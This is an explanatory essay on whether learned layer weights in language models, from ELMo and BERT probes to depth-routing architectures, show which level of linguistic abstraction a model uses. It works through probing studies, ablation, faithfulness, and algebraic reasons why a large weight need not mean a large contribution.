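# Do Learned Layer Weights Explain Which Level of Abstraction a Language Model Uses?

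## Layers, layer weights and the claim that weights reveal a level of abstraction

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all such models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer revises the numbers it receives from the layers before it. Some research methods and some newer architectures also learn layer weights, which are numbers that set how much of each layer's result enters a sum.

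Researchers often read these weights as a description of how the model works. They reason roughly that early layers handle the surface form of words, middle layers grammar and late layers meaning, so if training has put most of the weight on a late layer, the model relies on meaning. A version of this idea is as old as the technique. ELMo, a 2018 language model, supplied other programs with word vectors that blended its layers in learned proportions. *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing* (2019) describes this blend as scaling "the layers of linguistic abstraction" for the task at hand.

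If layer weights did reveal a model's level of abstraction, they would save researchers a great deal of work. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, hope that reverse-engineering a model's computations could explain known safety problems, turn up new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future systems. But the work is slow. Javadov (2026) points out in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* that an ordinary transformer has no explicit record of how information from different depths combines, so researchers have to infer it. Layer weights can be printed by anyone with access to the model. If the reasoning were sound, a bar chart of them would show whether a model screens job applications by what they mean or by the presence of certain words.

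### How a transformer builds a hidden state

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called the token embedding. These vectors then go through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both compute something from the current vectors and add the result back to them.

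The hidden state is the vector that the network holds for a token at a given depth. The layer update is the vector that one layer adds to it. Writing $h_0$ for the embedding and $u_i$ for the update from layer $i$, the hidden state after layer $l$ of a standard transformer is

$$h_l = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_l.$$

So a hidden state is a running total. As an example with vectors of two numbers (BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, uses 1,024), suppose the embedding is $(1, 0)$ and three layers add $(1, 2)$, then $(0, 1)$, then $(-2, 1)$. The hidden states after the three layers are $(2, 2)$, $(2, 3)$ and $(0, 4)$. Layer 3 cancels what the embedding and layer 1 added to the first number. Elhage and colleagues point out that information, once added, generally persists until a later layer deletes it, and they report hints that some components do this.

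Researchers count layers differently. They usually treat an attention part and its MLP as one layer, which gives BERT-large 24 layers. Work on weights over depth often counts the two parts separately, which gives 48. "Layer 12" of BERT-large can therefore be halfway up the network or a quarter of the way up.

### What linguists mean by levels

A level of abstraction here is a kind of linguistic information. In the sentence "The girl dropped the vase, and it broke", "dropped" at the level of word form is a string of letters ending in "-ed". Its part of speech is verb. Syntax covers how words group together and depend on one another. For example, "the vase" is a noun phrase and the object of "dropped". Semantic roles concern who did what to whom, so the girl is the one who drops and the vase is the thing that falls. Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing,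 such as "the vase" and "it".

Semantic roles are more abstract than syntax in that a phrase's role can stay the same when its grammatical position changes. The vase is the object in "She dropped the vase" and the subject in "The vase dropped", but in both it is the thing that falls.

Researchers use these categories largely because they come with annotated datasets. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) converted eight such tasks, from part of speech to coreference, into a common format in which the task is to predict a label for one or two spans of a sentence. But the categories aren't clearly ordered by level of abstraction. According to *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), linguists all accept that syntax and semantics are central to language but disagree about how strictly they can be separated. A single category can also cover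 very different problems. For example, some cases of coreference mostly need grammar, while linking "Obama" to "the former president" takes some knowledge of the world.

### A softmax over layers

The usual way to learn weights over layers is to give each layer a score, a plain number that training can push up or down, and to convert the scores into weights with a function named softmax. For scores $a_1, \dots, a_L$, the weight of layer $k$ is

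$$s_k = \frac{\exp(a_k)}{\exp(a_1) + \dots + \exp(a_L)}.$$

The weights are always positive and always sum to 1. With three layers and scores of 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which total 11.107. Dividing gives weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Applied to the three hidden states above, they yield

$$0.090\,(2,2) + 0.245\,(2,3) + 0.665\,(0,4) \approx (0.67,\ 3.58).$$

This is a scalar mix: a weighted sum of all layers with one softmax weight per layer, the same for every input. (In practice the mix usually includes the embedding as layer 0, and a further learned number scales the whole sum.)

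Softmax weights sum to 1, so raising one layer's weight lowers the others. Suppose training raises the score of layer 1 from 0 to 2 while layers 2 and 3 stay at 1 and 2. The weights become 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422, and layer 2 loses more than a third of its weight although its score did not change. A gate, by contrast, is a learned number that scales a pathway up or down, and several gates can all be high at once if nothing forces them to share a fixed total.

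### Where layer weights occur

The same formula turns up in three quite different places, and the difference matters more than the formula does.

Many layer weights are part of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states of a frozen model, whose own parameters stay fixed, to test what they can decode from those states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of a text and a probe that tries to recover part-of-speech tags from the model's internal vectors. A probe with access to every layer needs some way to combine them, and a scalar mix does this with very few extra parameters. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the mix for ELMo, where the weights were learned in a full task model, and *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and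 Pavlick, 2019) applied it in probes of BERT. In both cases the weights were learned after the language model was complete.

Layer weights can also be part of an output head that is trained together with the model. The output head is the last step and turns a vector into probabilities for the next token. Normally that vector is the final hidden state. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) describes a design in which the head instead takes a weighted sum of the embedding and the output of every attention and MLP part. In this design, the layers and the weights adapt to each other during training, and the model computes every prediction from the weighted sum.

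The third place is inside the forward pass, the computation that runs from the input text to the prediction. A depth-routing weight sets how much a later layer reads from an earlier source, where a source is the embedding, a layer update, or a block of layers summed together. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, show that an ordinary transformer already fits this description, with every weight fixed at 1. Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaces the ones with a softmax:

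$$\text{input to layer } l = \alpha_{0 \to l}\, h_0 + \alpha_{1 \to l}\, u_1 + \dots + \alpha_{l-1 \to l}\, u_{l-1}.$$

In the two-number example, a fourth layer would ordinarily receive the total, $(0, 4)$. With equal softmax weights of 0.25 on the embedding and the three updates, it would receive their average, $(0, 1)$. The Kimi Team starts training with equal weights like these. In a full network, changing one of these weights alters a layer's input, which changes that layer's update and potentially everything computed after it. Qin and colleagues cite Kimi K3 as a case of Attention Residuals being used in training at the trillion-parameter scale.

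The record is also small. The largest model in the Kimi Team's report has 54 layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, and each reads from at most ten sources, so the record contains at most 540 layer weights per token.

Layer weights can be fixed or can vary with the input. A scalar mix uses one set of weights for all text, and so does *DenseFormer* (2024), an architecture with learned weights over depth inside the forward pass. Such weights can describe at most a general tendency. They can't explain why a model handled two sentences differently, because they were the same for both. In Attention Residuals, each layer learns one query vector, which the network compares with the content of each source at the current token. The query is fixed after training, but the sources differ from token to token, so the weights do too. A chart that averages these weights over thousands of tokens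 again shows only a general tendency.

Layers can be combined by soft weighting or hard selection. Softmax never gives a layer a weight of exactly zero, so every layer contributes to the sum, if only slightly. Hard selection uses some layers and drops the rest. Peters and colleagues treat the older practice of using only the top layer as the simplest special case of their mix, with weights of 0, 0 and 1. In the running example, this would return $(0, 4)$ instead of $(0.67, 3.58)$. Some models use hard selection to choose which layers to run. A zero then means that the layer did nothing for that input, which is a much stronger claim than a small weight in a sum would support.

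### The inference in four premises

To get from "the weight on this layer is high" to "the model uses this level of abstraction", one needs all of the following:

1. The weights belong to the model being explained.
2. A weight measures a contribution.
3. A layer stands for a level of abstraction.
4. The model's behavior depends on the weighted route.

Whether the layer weights belong to the model depends mostly on where they are. A probe's weights are outside the model, since the frozen model would produce the same outputs without the probe. Weights in a jointly trained output head or in the forward pass are part of the model by construction. The inference requires that the weights belong to the model, but meeting this requirement doesn't show that the other premises are true.

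Each layer's vector is multiplied by its weight before being added to the sum. Treating the weight alone as the layer's contribution therefore assumes that the vectors are comparable from layer to layer.

There is an intuitive argument for linking layers to levels of abstraction. *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (2018) suggests, as one possible explanation of its results, that each layer uses the shallower syntactic information from the layer below to construct something more abstract. Each layer would then have a characteristic level. This would not show that a layer holds only that level or that no other layer holds it, and inferring a level from layer weights requires both to be at least roughly true.

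The weights explain what the model does only if the model depends on the paths with high weights. A network can carry the same information along several paths, so it may not need a path with a high weight. The fact that decides the answer could also travel along a path with a low weight.

People who learn layer weights often claim less than this. In the BERT study, Tenney and colleagues take a higher weight as evidence that a layer contains more information related to a task, and they warn that finding a pattern doesn't reveal how the model uses it. Their claim is about what a probe can find, so it doesn't require the premises that the weights belong to the model and that behavior depends on the route. Readers go wrong when they conclude that the model uses the information a layer contains, without noticing that this conclusion needs more support.

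### Ablation, faithfulness and plausibility

The standard way to check whether a model depends on a component is ablation, which means removing or masking the component and measuring how the output changes. To ablate a source in depth routing, Javadov sets its weight to zero and rescales the others so that they again sum to 1. In the softmax example, ablating layer 3 changes the weights from 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 to 0.269, 0.731 and 0. If the model's answers barely change, it did not need that route for those inputs, although other routes may have supplied the same information.

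"Ablation" can also mean training new models with part of the design changed. The Kimi Team does this in its "ablation study", for instance by replacing the content-dependent weights with fixed learned numbers. This tests whether a design choice helps a model learn, not what an already trained model relies on.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places such evidence on a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association, the next is intervention, and the top is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Noticing that a high weight accompanies a certain task is association. Ablation is intervention, so it is stronger evidence, but it doesn't perfectly isolate one component's effect, because changing that component also changes how the rest of the network processes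 everything else.

Ablation helps to establish whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts reasoning that did not produce the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

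Layer weights are especially exposed to this problem. A chart in which the weights for part of speech peak low in the network and those for coreference peak high would look right to anyone who has studied linguistics, so it would be plausible even if it didn't reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness for this reason. They also reject the idea that some mechanisms are inherently interpretable and need no testing, and this applies to layer weights that are built into an architecture. Because any explanation simplifies, some input will always expose a gap between it and the model. They therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful outright.

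## Layer weights learned by probes on frozen models

Peters and colleagues introduced the scalar mix in 2018 to get better features out of a language model, and any insight into the model was a side benefit. At the time, people usually fed the vectors from a pretrained language model's top layer into a separate task model, such as one that answers questions about a passage. The scalar mix instead let each task model learn its own blend of all the layers.

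The main studies of these weights date from 2018 to 2020 and examine models that are now mostly of historical interest. This section describes them in some detail because the practice of interpreting layer weights as levels of abstraction comes largely from them.

### ELMo's blend

ELMo has one layer of token vectors and two layers of LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. In each layer one LSTM reads forward and another backward, and ELMo joins their vectors end to end. Each word therefore comes with three vectors, which the task model combines as

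$$\text{ELMo}_k = \gamma\,(s_0 h_{k,0} + s_1 h_{k,1} + s_2 h_{k,2}).$$

Here $k$ is the word's position, the $s$ values are softmax weights, and $\gamma$ is a single number that scales the whole sum. The language model stays frozen, and training the task model sets $\gamma$ and the weights.

Some of the training runs depended on the scale factor $\gamma$, which helps to correct for the difference in distribution between ELMo's vectors and the task model's. When Peters and colleagues used only the top layer and left $\gamma$ out, the score on SNLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another) fell well below that of a model without ELMo, and training on semantic roles failed completely. ELMo's three layers also differ from one another in distribution, and it sometimes helped to apply layer normalization, which brings each vector to a standard mean and spread, before weighting them.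 Without that step, a small weight on a long vector can add more to the sum than a large weight on a short one.

Peters and colleagues sometimes added a penalty that pulls the weights toward a plain average of the layers. By varying its strength, they could compare an average with a freely learned mix on development data:

| Task | No ELMo | Top layer only | Nearly equal weights | Freely learned weights |
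|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 80.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 88.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| Semantic roles | 81.6 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

Most of the gain comes from using ELMo at all. Letting the layer weights differ from a plain average adds 0.2 points on each task. This suggests that quite different weights could work about equally well.

The learned weights are hard to interpret as levels of abstraction. In separate tests of single layers, ELMo's first LSTM layer was better for part of speech (97.3% accuracy, against 96.8% for the top layer), and the top layer was better for telling word senses apart (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 69.0 against 67.4). These results suggest that the first layer is the more syntactic one. But when the blend of layers was used as input to the task model, training on coreference and question answering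 put most of the weight on the first LSTM layer.

In a follow-up, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, the same group (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) found something similar with other networks. They trained LSTM, transformer and convolutional language models and fed each into four task models. On MultiNLI, another entailment test, the mix for the six-layer transformer put heavy weight on the word embeddings and the first layer. This was probably because the task model had its own LSTMs, plus attention between the two sentences, and could work out much of the meaning from fairly raw input. The weights therefore depend partly on what the task model can do itself, and heavy weight on the lower layers doesn't necessarily mean that judging entailment takes little more than word forms.

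### The BERT pipeline study

BERT is a transformer that Google trained mainly to fill in masked words, using the text on both sides of each gap. Tenney and colleagues asked where in BERT different kinds of linguistic information sit. Their comparison was the classical pipeline of older language software, which tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then found names, assigned semantic roles and finally resolved coreference. They used eight tasks:

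| Task | What the probe has to predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The word class of one word | "dropped" is a past-tense verb |
| Constituents | The type of a phrase | "the vase" is a noun phrase |
| Dependencies | The grammatical link between two words | "vase" is the object of "dropped" |
| Entities | The kind of thing a name refers to | "Disney" is an organization |
| Semantic roles | What part a phrase plays in an event | "the girl" is the one who drops |
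| Coreference | Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | "the vase" and "it" do |
| Semantic proto-roles | Finer properties of a participant | whether the girl is aware of dropping it |
| Relations | How two things are connected | a burst pipe and water pressure: effect and cause |

Researchers still use these tasks. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) includes versions of them whose training sets range from 4,879 examples for proto-roles to about 2.1 million for constituents, so the weights for one task can be learned from hundreds of times more data than the weights for another.

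The probe takes every hidden state that frozen BERT produces for a sentence. For BERT-large, that is 25 vectors per token, one from the embedding and one from each of the 24 layers. A scalar mix with its own scale factor combines these into one vector per token. A small attention step then pools the tokens of each span into a single vector, and a small two-layer network predicts the label from one or two of these span vectors. Training adjusts the mix, the attention step and the network, but not BERT. Each task gets its own set of 25 mixing weights.

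To summarize a set of weights, Tenney and colleagues computed the center of gravity, which is the average layer index weighted by the mix:

$$E_s[\ell] = 0 \cdot s_0 + 1 \cdot s_1 + \dots + L \cdot s_L.$$

With weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 on layers 1 to 3 and zero on the embedding, the center of gravity is $0.090 + 0.490 + 1.995 = 2.575$. They read a higher value as a sign that the information for a task is in higher layers.

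They did not want to rely on the weights alone. As they point out, training learns the weights as parameters, so the weights aren't a distribution over examples and can't directly show at which layer an example becomes solvable. For that they used cumulative scoring. They trained a separate probe for each depth, with access to the embedding and all layers up to that depth, which comes to 25 probes per task for BERT-large. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in F1 when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the expected layer is

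$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{1 \cdot \Delta_1 + 2 \cdot \Delta_2 + \dots + L \cdot \Delta_L}{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_L}.$$

Suppose a probe scores 80 with the embedding only, 90 after adding layer 1, 94 after adding layer 2 and 95 after adding layer 3. The improvements are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is $(10 + 8 + 3)/15 = 1.4$.

These made-up scores could occur together with the made-up weights above, which gave 2.575. A hidden state is a running total, so a late layer can still contain information that an early layer made available. A probe with access to all layers may put its weight on a late one because that layer also lets it solve the few hard cases, even though most cases were already solvable near the bottom.

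### Where the two statistics part ways

Tenney and colleagues' study is best known for concluding that the tasks appear in the order of the classical pipeline: part of speech lowest, then parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. Later work has challenged this order, but even in the study's own results, the evidence for it comes much more from cumulative scoring than from the layer weights.

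Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, correlated both statistics with the eight tasks' positions in the pipeline. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the center of gravity. With eight tasks, a correlation of 0.319 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). This doesn't prove that the weights are unrelated to the pipeline, but the centers of gravity alone give little evidence of one.

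Much of the disagreement comes from proto-roles and relations, two of the most semantic tasks. Tenney and colleagues found that cumulative scores on these tasks kept improving up to the highest layers, which gives a high expected layer, but the mixing weights were close to uniform. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 have a center of gravity of 12, so the center of gravity can't distinguish a task with no preferred layer from one whose weight is all on layer 12. To separate these cases, Tenney and colleagues also reported how far each set of weights was from uniform, but people tend to omit this number when they repeat the main result.

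The two statistics also differ on depth in general. According to Niu and colleagues, the improvement in F1 peaks within the first four layers for every task, and in layer 1 for six of the eight. The mixing weights tend to concentrate in higher layers. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow cues are enough to guess many examples. That is plausible, and it means that "the layer for coreference" can refer to at least two things, the layer where most examples become solvable or the layers the full probe weights most. A weakness of the expected layer is that adding a layer often lowers a probe's score, perhaps through overfitting, and each drop enters the formula as a negative number.

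Cumulative scoring also let the researchers follow single sentences through the layers, which isn't possible with fixed weights. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the predicted entity type of "toronto" changes from a place to an organization (the team) somewhere in layers 3 to 7, after the probes have settled on its semantic role by layers 2 to 3. Tenney and colleagues take such cases to show that BERT can revise low-level decisions in light of high-level information. BERT may well do this, but each prediction comes from a separately trained probe, so the direct evidence is only that these probes disagree.

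Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and said that further research would have to establish whether the trends hold beyond BERT. They also noted that a pattern may exist even if a probe doesn't find it. Because probes don't show how a model uses the information they find, they recommended combining probes with studies of how models behave.

### Dutch and multilingual BERT

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, ran a similar analysis on two 12-layer models, the Dutch BERTje and multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They probed both on Dutch data for part of speech (two datasets), dependencies (two datasets), entities and coreference.

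The weights form smooth curves across layers, generally rising to a peak between layers 5 and 9 and then falling toward the top. The probe learns 13 separate scores with no information about which layers are neighbors, so random noise would have produced a jagged curve. The curves for part of speech and dependencies also look much the same on both datasets, even though the texts come from different genres. So the weights do reflect something real in the hidden states. But smoothness doesn't show that each layer has its own specialty. Neighboring hidden states differ by a single layer update, so they would probably be similarly useful to a probe whatever they contained.

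De Vries and colleagues attribute the fall at the top to BERT's training objective. The last layers have to produce word pieces again, and the model may lose some generalizations in the process. Multilingual BERT peaks earlier than BERTje on every task, perhaps because its large vocabulary and many languages mean it has to start turning back to word pieces sooner. They also note that a center measure matches the peak only if the weights are roughly normally distributed.

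They also warn that the probe tunes its weights only on training data, so the weights may not reflect how much each layer matters for text the probe hasn't seen. People who publish such charts often omit this warning. On test data, access to an additional layer sometimes made the probe worse, which suggests overfitting. Most of these layers were where the weights were already declining, so the charts were roughly right, but the weights had not fallen far enough to keep those layers from hurting the probe's performance.

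De Vries and colleagues also trained a separate part-of-speech probe on each of the 13 layers of both models. For 85% of the test tokens, all 26 probes gave the right tag, so the choice of layer made no difference. For the remaining 1,720 tokens, results differed between layers, and the trend varied by part of speech. Verbs kept getting easier to recognize over more layers than nouns did, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers. A single set of layer weights for "part of speech" averages over these differences.

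### Whose weights they are

When a probe is trained on a frozen model, the layer weights belong to the probe. This makes the first premise of the inference, that they belong to the model being explained, false. BERT never computes the weighted sum, and its output comes from the top layer.

One could reply that a thermometer isn't part of the patient either, and that an external instrument can still measure something internal. This is fair, but a good thermometer gives about the same reading whoever holds it. Layer weights change with the probe, while the model stays exactly the same:

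- In the ELMo experiments, the mix at the input of the task model favored the first LSTM layer, but a second mix at its output was fairly balanced. The language model was the same in both places.
- Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, gave each of the two words in a pair its own scalar mix, where the earlier BERT study had used a shared one. To label the role of "I" in "I saw a cat", the probe can then read "I" and "saw" from different depths. The two sets of weights sometimes differed substantially, in ways that made linguistic sense.
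- In the follow-up to ELMo, the weights for semantic roles came out almost constant, because the researchers had to penalize uneven weights to keep training stable. A flat chart in this case is a fact about the penalty.

The type of probe can also matter. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) compares a conventional trained classifier with a method that gets the label from the language model through a prompt, and computes a center of gravity for each. The centers of gravity for part of speech and constituents are higher in the network with prompting than with the classifier.

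Researchers have nevertheless kept using the weights to infer where a model encodes information. *What does BERT learn about prosody?* (2023) reports that a part-of-speech probe put most of its weight on layers 0 to 4, and concludes that most of the information seems to come from those layers. De Vries and colleagues had found the largest weights for the same task in layers 5 to 9. The two studies used different languages, models and probes, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to say at what depth BERT encodes part of speech without specifying the model and the probe.

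### What a probe's preference is evidence of

A good defense of these weights is that they show where information is easiest to decode. The probe is small and can do little computation of its own. It receives every layer at once, and training moves the weights toward whatever mix reduces its errors. If the weight concentrates on layer 7, that layer presumably represents the information in a form that a small classifier can use.

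The defense has some direct support. In their follow-up to ELMo, Peters and colleagues also trained separate linear classifiers on each layer to recover phrase structure. These did best at or near the layers that got the largest weights in the full parser, so a method that doesn't involve the weights gave a similar result. This check covers only one of the four tasks, however, and on entailment the largest weights were at the bottom of the transformer, for what look like quite different reasons.

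"Easiest to decode" is also a more accurate description than "contains the most information". BERT computes every layer from the same input text, so no layer can contain more information, in the information-theoretic sense, about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, though a layer can make that information easier to extract. This limit applies whichever way one settles a dispute that Niu and colleagues describe, over whether to interpret a probe's accuracy as ease of extraction or as mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another).

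The weights support claims about which layers most help a particular kind of probe trained on particular labels. An engineer building a part-of-speech tagger on top of a frozen model can use the weights to choose layers, and a researcher can use them to decide where to start looking for a mechanism. Kuznetsov and Gurevych interpret their own weights this way, saying that a higher weight makes it more likely that the probe draws on that layer.

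A layer's high weight doesn't establish that the model itself uses the information there. The probe is trained only to reproduce thousands of human labels, whereas BERT was trained without them and for a different objective. Suppose layer 7 encodes whether a word is a noun along a direction that no later layer uses. A probe would find that direction and weight layer 7 heavily, but erasing the direction would leave BERT's output unchanged. BERT might also rely on grammatical information in layer 3 that gets little weight because the probe can extract the same information more easily from layer 7.

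A result recounted by Kuznetsov and Gurevych suggests that this gap between finding and using information occurs in practice. In 2019, Kovaleva and colleagues identified two attention heads in BERT (the units that move information between tokens) that seemed to track semantic relations from FrameNet, a database of roles such as buyer and seller. They then disabled both heads in BERT models fine-tuned for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and performance didn't drop. It took this experiment to show that the models didn't need those two heads for GLUE. Other heads may have carried the same information, and GLUE may not require much of it.

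## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

Even where layer weights are part of the model, reading them as an explanation requires the second premise, that a weight measures a layer's contribution. But a layer's contribution to a weighted sum depends on its weight, its vector, and how that vector relates to the other layers' vectors.

Most of the problems below follow from algebra, so they don't depend on how large or recent a model is. How much they matter in a particular model has to be measured, and there is less evidence on that.

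### Layers with different scales

Consider a scalar mix over three layers, numbered 0 to 2, with equal weights of 1/3 and a scale factor of 1. Now suppose that the top layer's vectors are twice as long but otherwise the same. A probe can compensate by halving that layer's weight relative to the others. Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so the new weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the scale factor drops to 5/6:

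$$\tfrac{5}{6}\,(0.4\,h_0 + 0.4\,h_1 + 0.2 \cdot 2h_2) = \tfrac{1}{3}h_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}h_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}h_2.$$

The sum is the same for every token, so the probe makes the same predictions. But the center of gravity falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and the top layer now seems to matter half as much as each of the others.

More generally, if layer $k$'s vectors become $c_k$ times as long, subtracting $\ln c_k$ from its score and adjusting the scale factor compensates exactly. For example, if the length doubles, the score falls by 0.69. Given suitable lengths, any set of softmax weights can therefore produce the same function as any other set. Training may not find the exact compensating weights, but they give the same loss as before the change in length, so minimizing the loss can push the weights toward them.

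This matters more because the length of a hidden state does not reflect its importance to the model. Most current transformers normalize the final hidden state before predicting the next token, so doubling its length would not change the predictions.

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues argue in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) that differences in scale have misled researchers. Their example is XLNet, a 2019 model related to BERT that learns to predict the tokens of a text in shuffled orders. Toshniwal and colleagues had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding layer for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues measured the vectors for 500 tokens and found that XLNet's embeddings are far shorter than the hidden states in its other layers. In their view, the large weight on the embedding layer just compensates for its shorter vectors.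 BERT's vectors are much more similar in length across layers, but Fayyaz and colleagues caution that even small differences might affect conclusions about BERT.

The vector lengths alone don't prove that the embedding contributes little, since a layer with short vectors can still be useful. Fayyaz and colleagues provide better evidence by training a separate probe on each layer, so the layers don't need comparable scales. They scored each layer by compression, which is roughly how many times shorter a description of the correct labels becomes when it can use that layer. For grammatical dependencies in XLNet, compression is 5.0 at the embedding and peaks at 14.1 in layer 6. Compression on the other tasks, including coreference, also starts low and improves toward the middle layers. The mixing weights weren't entirely wrong, though, since compression also shows that XLNet's linguistic information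 is concentrated in earlier layers than BERT's.

A simple correction is to multiply each weight by the typical length, or norm, of the vectors it applies to. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025) did this in *MUDDFormer* for the architecture of the same name, which uses small networks to compute new depth-routing weights for every token. Its hidden states vary a lot in norm, so they scaled the weights by each layer's average norm before plotting them. Each layer has four inputs, one of which supplies the content that attention moves between tokens. In the rescaled charts for that input, most layers have a prominent weight on the first layer's output. Because the correction uses averages, it could still be far off for an unusual token.

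Attention Residuals has the opposite problem. The Kimi Team normalizes each source before comparing it with the query, so that long vectors don't automatically get large weights. But the network then applies those weights to the original, unnormalized vectors. If a source became ten times as long, its weight would stay the same but its contribution would be ten times as large.

Weight and contribution differ even in an ordinary transformer, where every update has a weight of 1 but some updates are larger than others. According to the Kimi Team, the running total grows with depth, so later layers have to learn increasingly large outputs to have much influence on it.

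Fayyaz and colleagues suggest normalizing every vector just before mixing. This makes the vectors equally long, but layers can still differ in how much of that length is informative. Suppose one layer represents nouns as $(10, 1)$ and verbs as $(10, -1)$, while another represents nouns as $(0, 10)$ and verbs as $(0, -10)$. All four vectors are about 10 long, so normalization barely changes their relative sizes. Only the second number separates nouns from verbs, and its size in the first layer is a tenth of its size in the second. A probe would need to give the first layer ten times the weight to get the same signal from it.

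### Hidden states that contain one another

Normalization also leaves a problem that has nothing to do with length. Because a hidden state is a running total, any weight on it applies to the embedding and to every update so far. Writing out a mix of three hidden states gives

$$s_1(h_0 + u_1) + s_2(h_0 + u_1 + u_2) + s_3(h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + u_3)$$
$$= (s_1 + s_2 + s_3)(h_0 + u_1) + (s_2 + s_3)\,u_2 + s_3\,u_3.$$

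Each update gets the total weight of its own layer and all later layers:

$$w_j = s_j + s_{j+1} + \dots + s_L.$$

The Kimi Team represents the running totals of an ordinary transformer as a triangular matrix of ones. Multiplying the weights on hidden states by that matrix converts them into weights on updates. For weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.9 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

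The order of the layers reverses when one counts updates instead of hidden states, and layer 3 goes from having by far the largest weight to having the smallest. The embedding also gets a weight of 1.0, although the mix didn't include it as a separate item. If the embedding counts as layer 0, the center of gravity falls from 2.6 to about 1.4.

Softmax weights are always positive, so $w_j$ always falls from one layer to the next. A scalar mix over hidden states can therefore never give a late update more weight than an early one, even when the top layers have the largest softmax weights. The closest it can get is to weight all the updates about equally, which it does by putting nearly all its weight on the top layer, so a probe that appears to use only the top layer can be using every layer's work about equally.

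Equal weights on hidden states also become unequal when converted to weights on layer updates. If the embedding and 24 layers have equal weights as hidden states, the embedding has a weight of 1 after conversion, layer 12's update has 0.52 and layer 24's has 0.04. The center of gravity therefore falls from layer 12 to layer 8.

Both ways of counting are valid. The weights on hidden states describe where in the network a probe reads, while the weights on updates describe how strongly each layer's own update enters the sum. A high weight on layer 20's hidden state therefore doesn't show that what layer 20 does is important.

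The conversion is exact only if the hidden state is a plain running total. BERT normalizes the total after every addition, which rescales everything added so far. The numbers for BERT would therefore be different and would vary from token to token. The hidden states would still overlap, because normalizing a total doesn't remove its earlier parts.

Depth-routing weights need the same care, because architectures differ in what they use as sources. Attention Residuals uses layer updates, so no conversion is necessary. MUDDFormer uses full layer outputs, each of which already includes a weighted mix of earlier outputs. Finding the total weight on an early update in MUDDFormer therefore requires adding up every path by which it reaches the later layer. Published descriptions also sometimes disagree about the sources. Xiao and colleagues write DenseFormer as a weighted sum of full layer outputs,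 but the Kimi Team writes it as a weighted sum of updates in its comparison of architectures, so the same printed weights would mean different things under the two descriptions.

Grouping layers into blocks also limits what the weights can show. In its 48-billion-parameter model, the Kimi Team adds up the updates from six layers at a time and gives the network one source per block. Every update in a finished block then has the same weight, so a high weight on the block doesn't show which of the six layers matter.

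### Layers that are nearly the same

Neighboring hidden states differ by only one update, and deep in a network the running total can be much longer than the update. Cosine similarity, a common measure for comparing directions, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If an update is perpendicular to the running total and a quarter as long, the hidden states before and after it have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Xiao and colleagues found similarities above 0.97 between the inputs of adjacent later layers in Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary transformer with 32 layers.

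When two layers are this similar, many different weightings give nearly the same result. For example, if two vectors of length 1 have a similarity of 0.97, changing their weights from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.75 would reverse a bar chart of the weights but move the weighted sum by only about 12% of its length. At a similarity of 0.99, the sum would move by about 7%.

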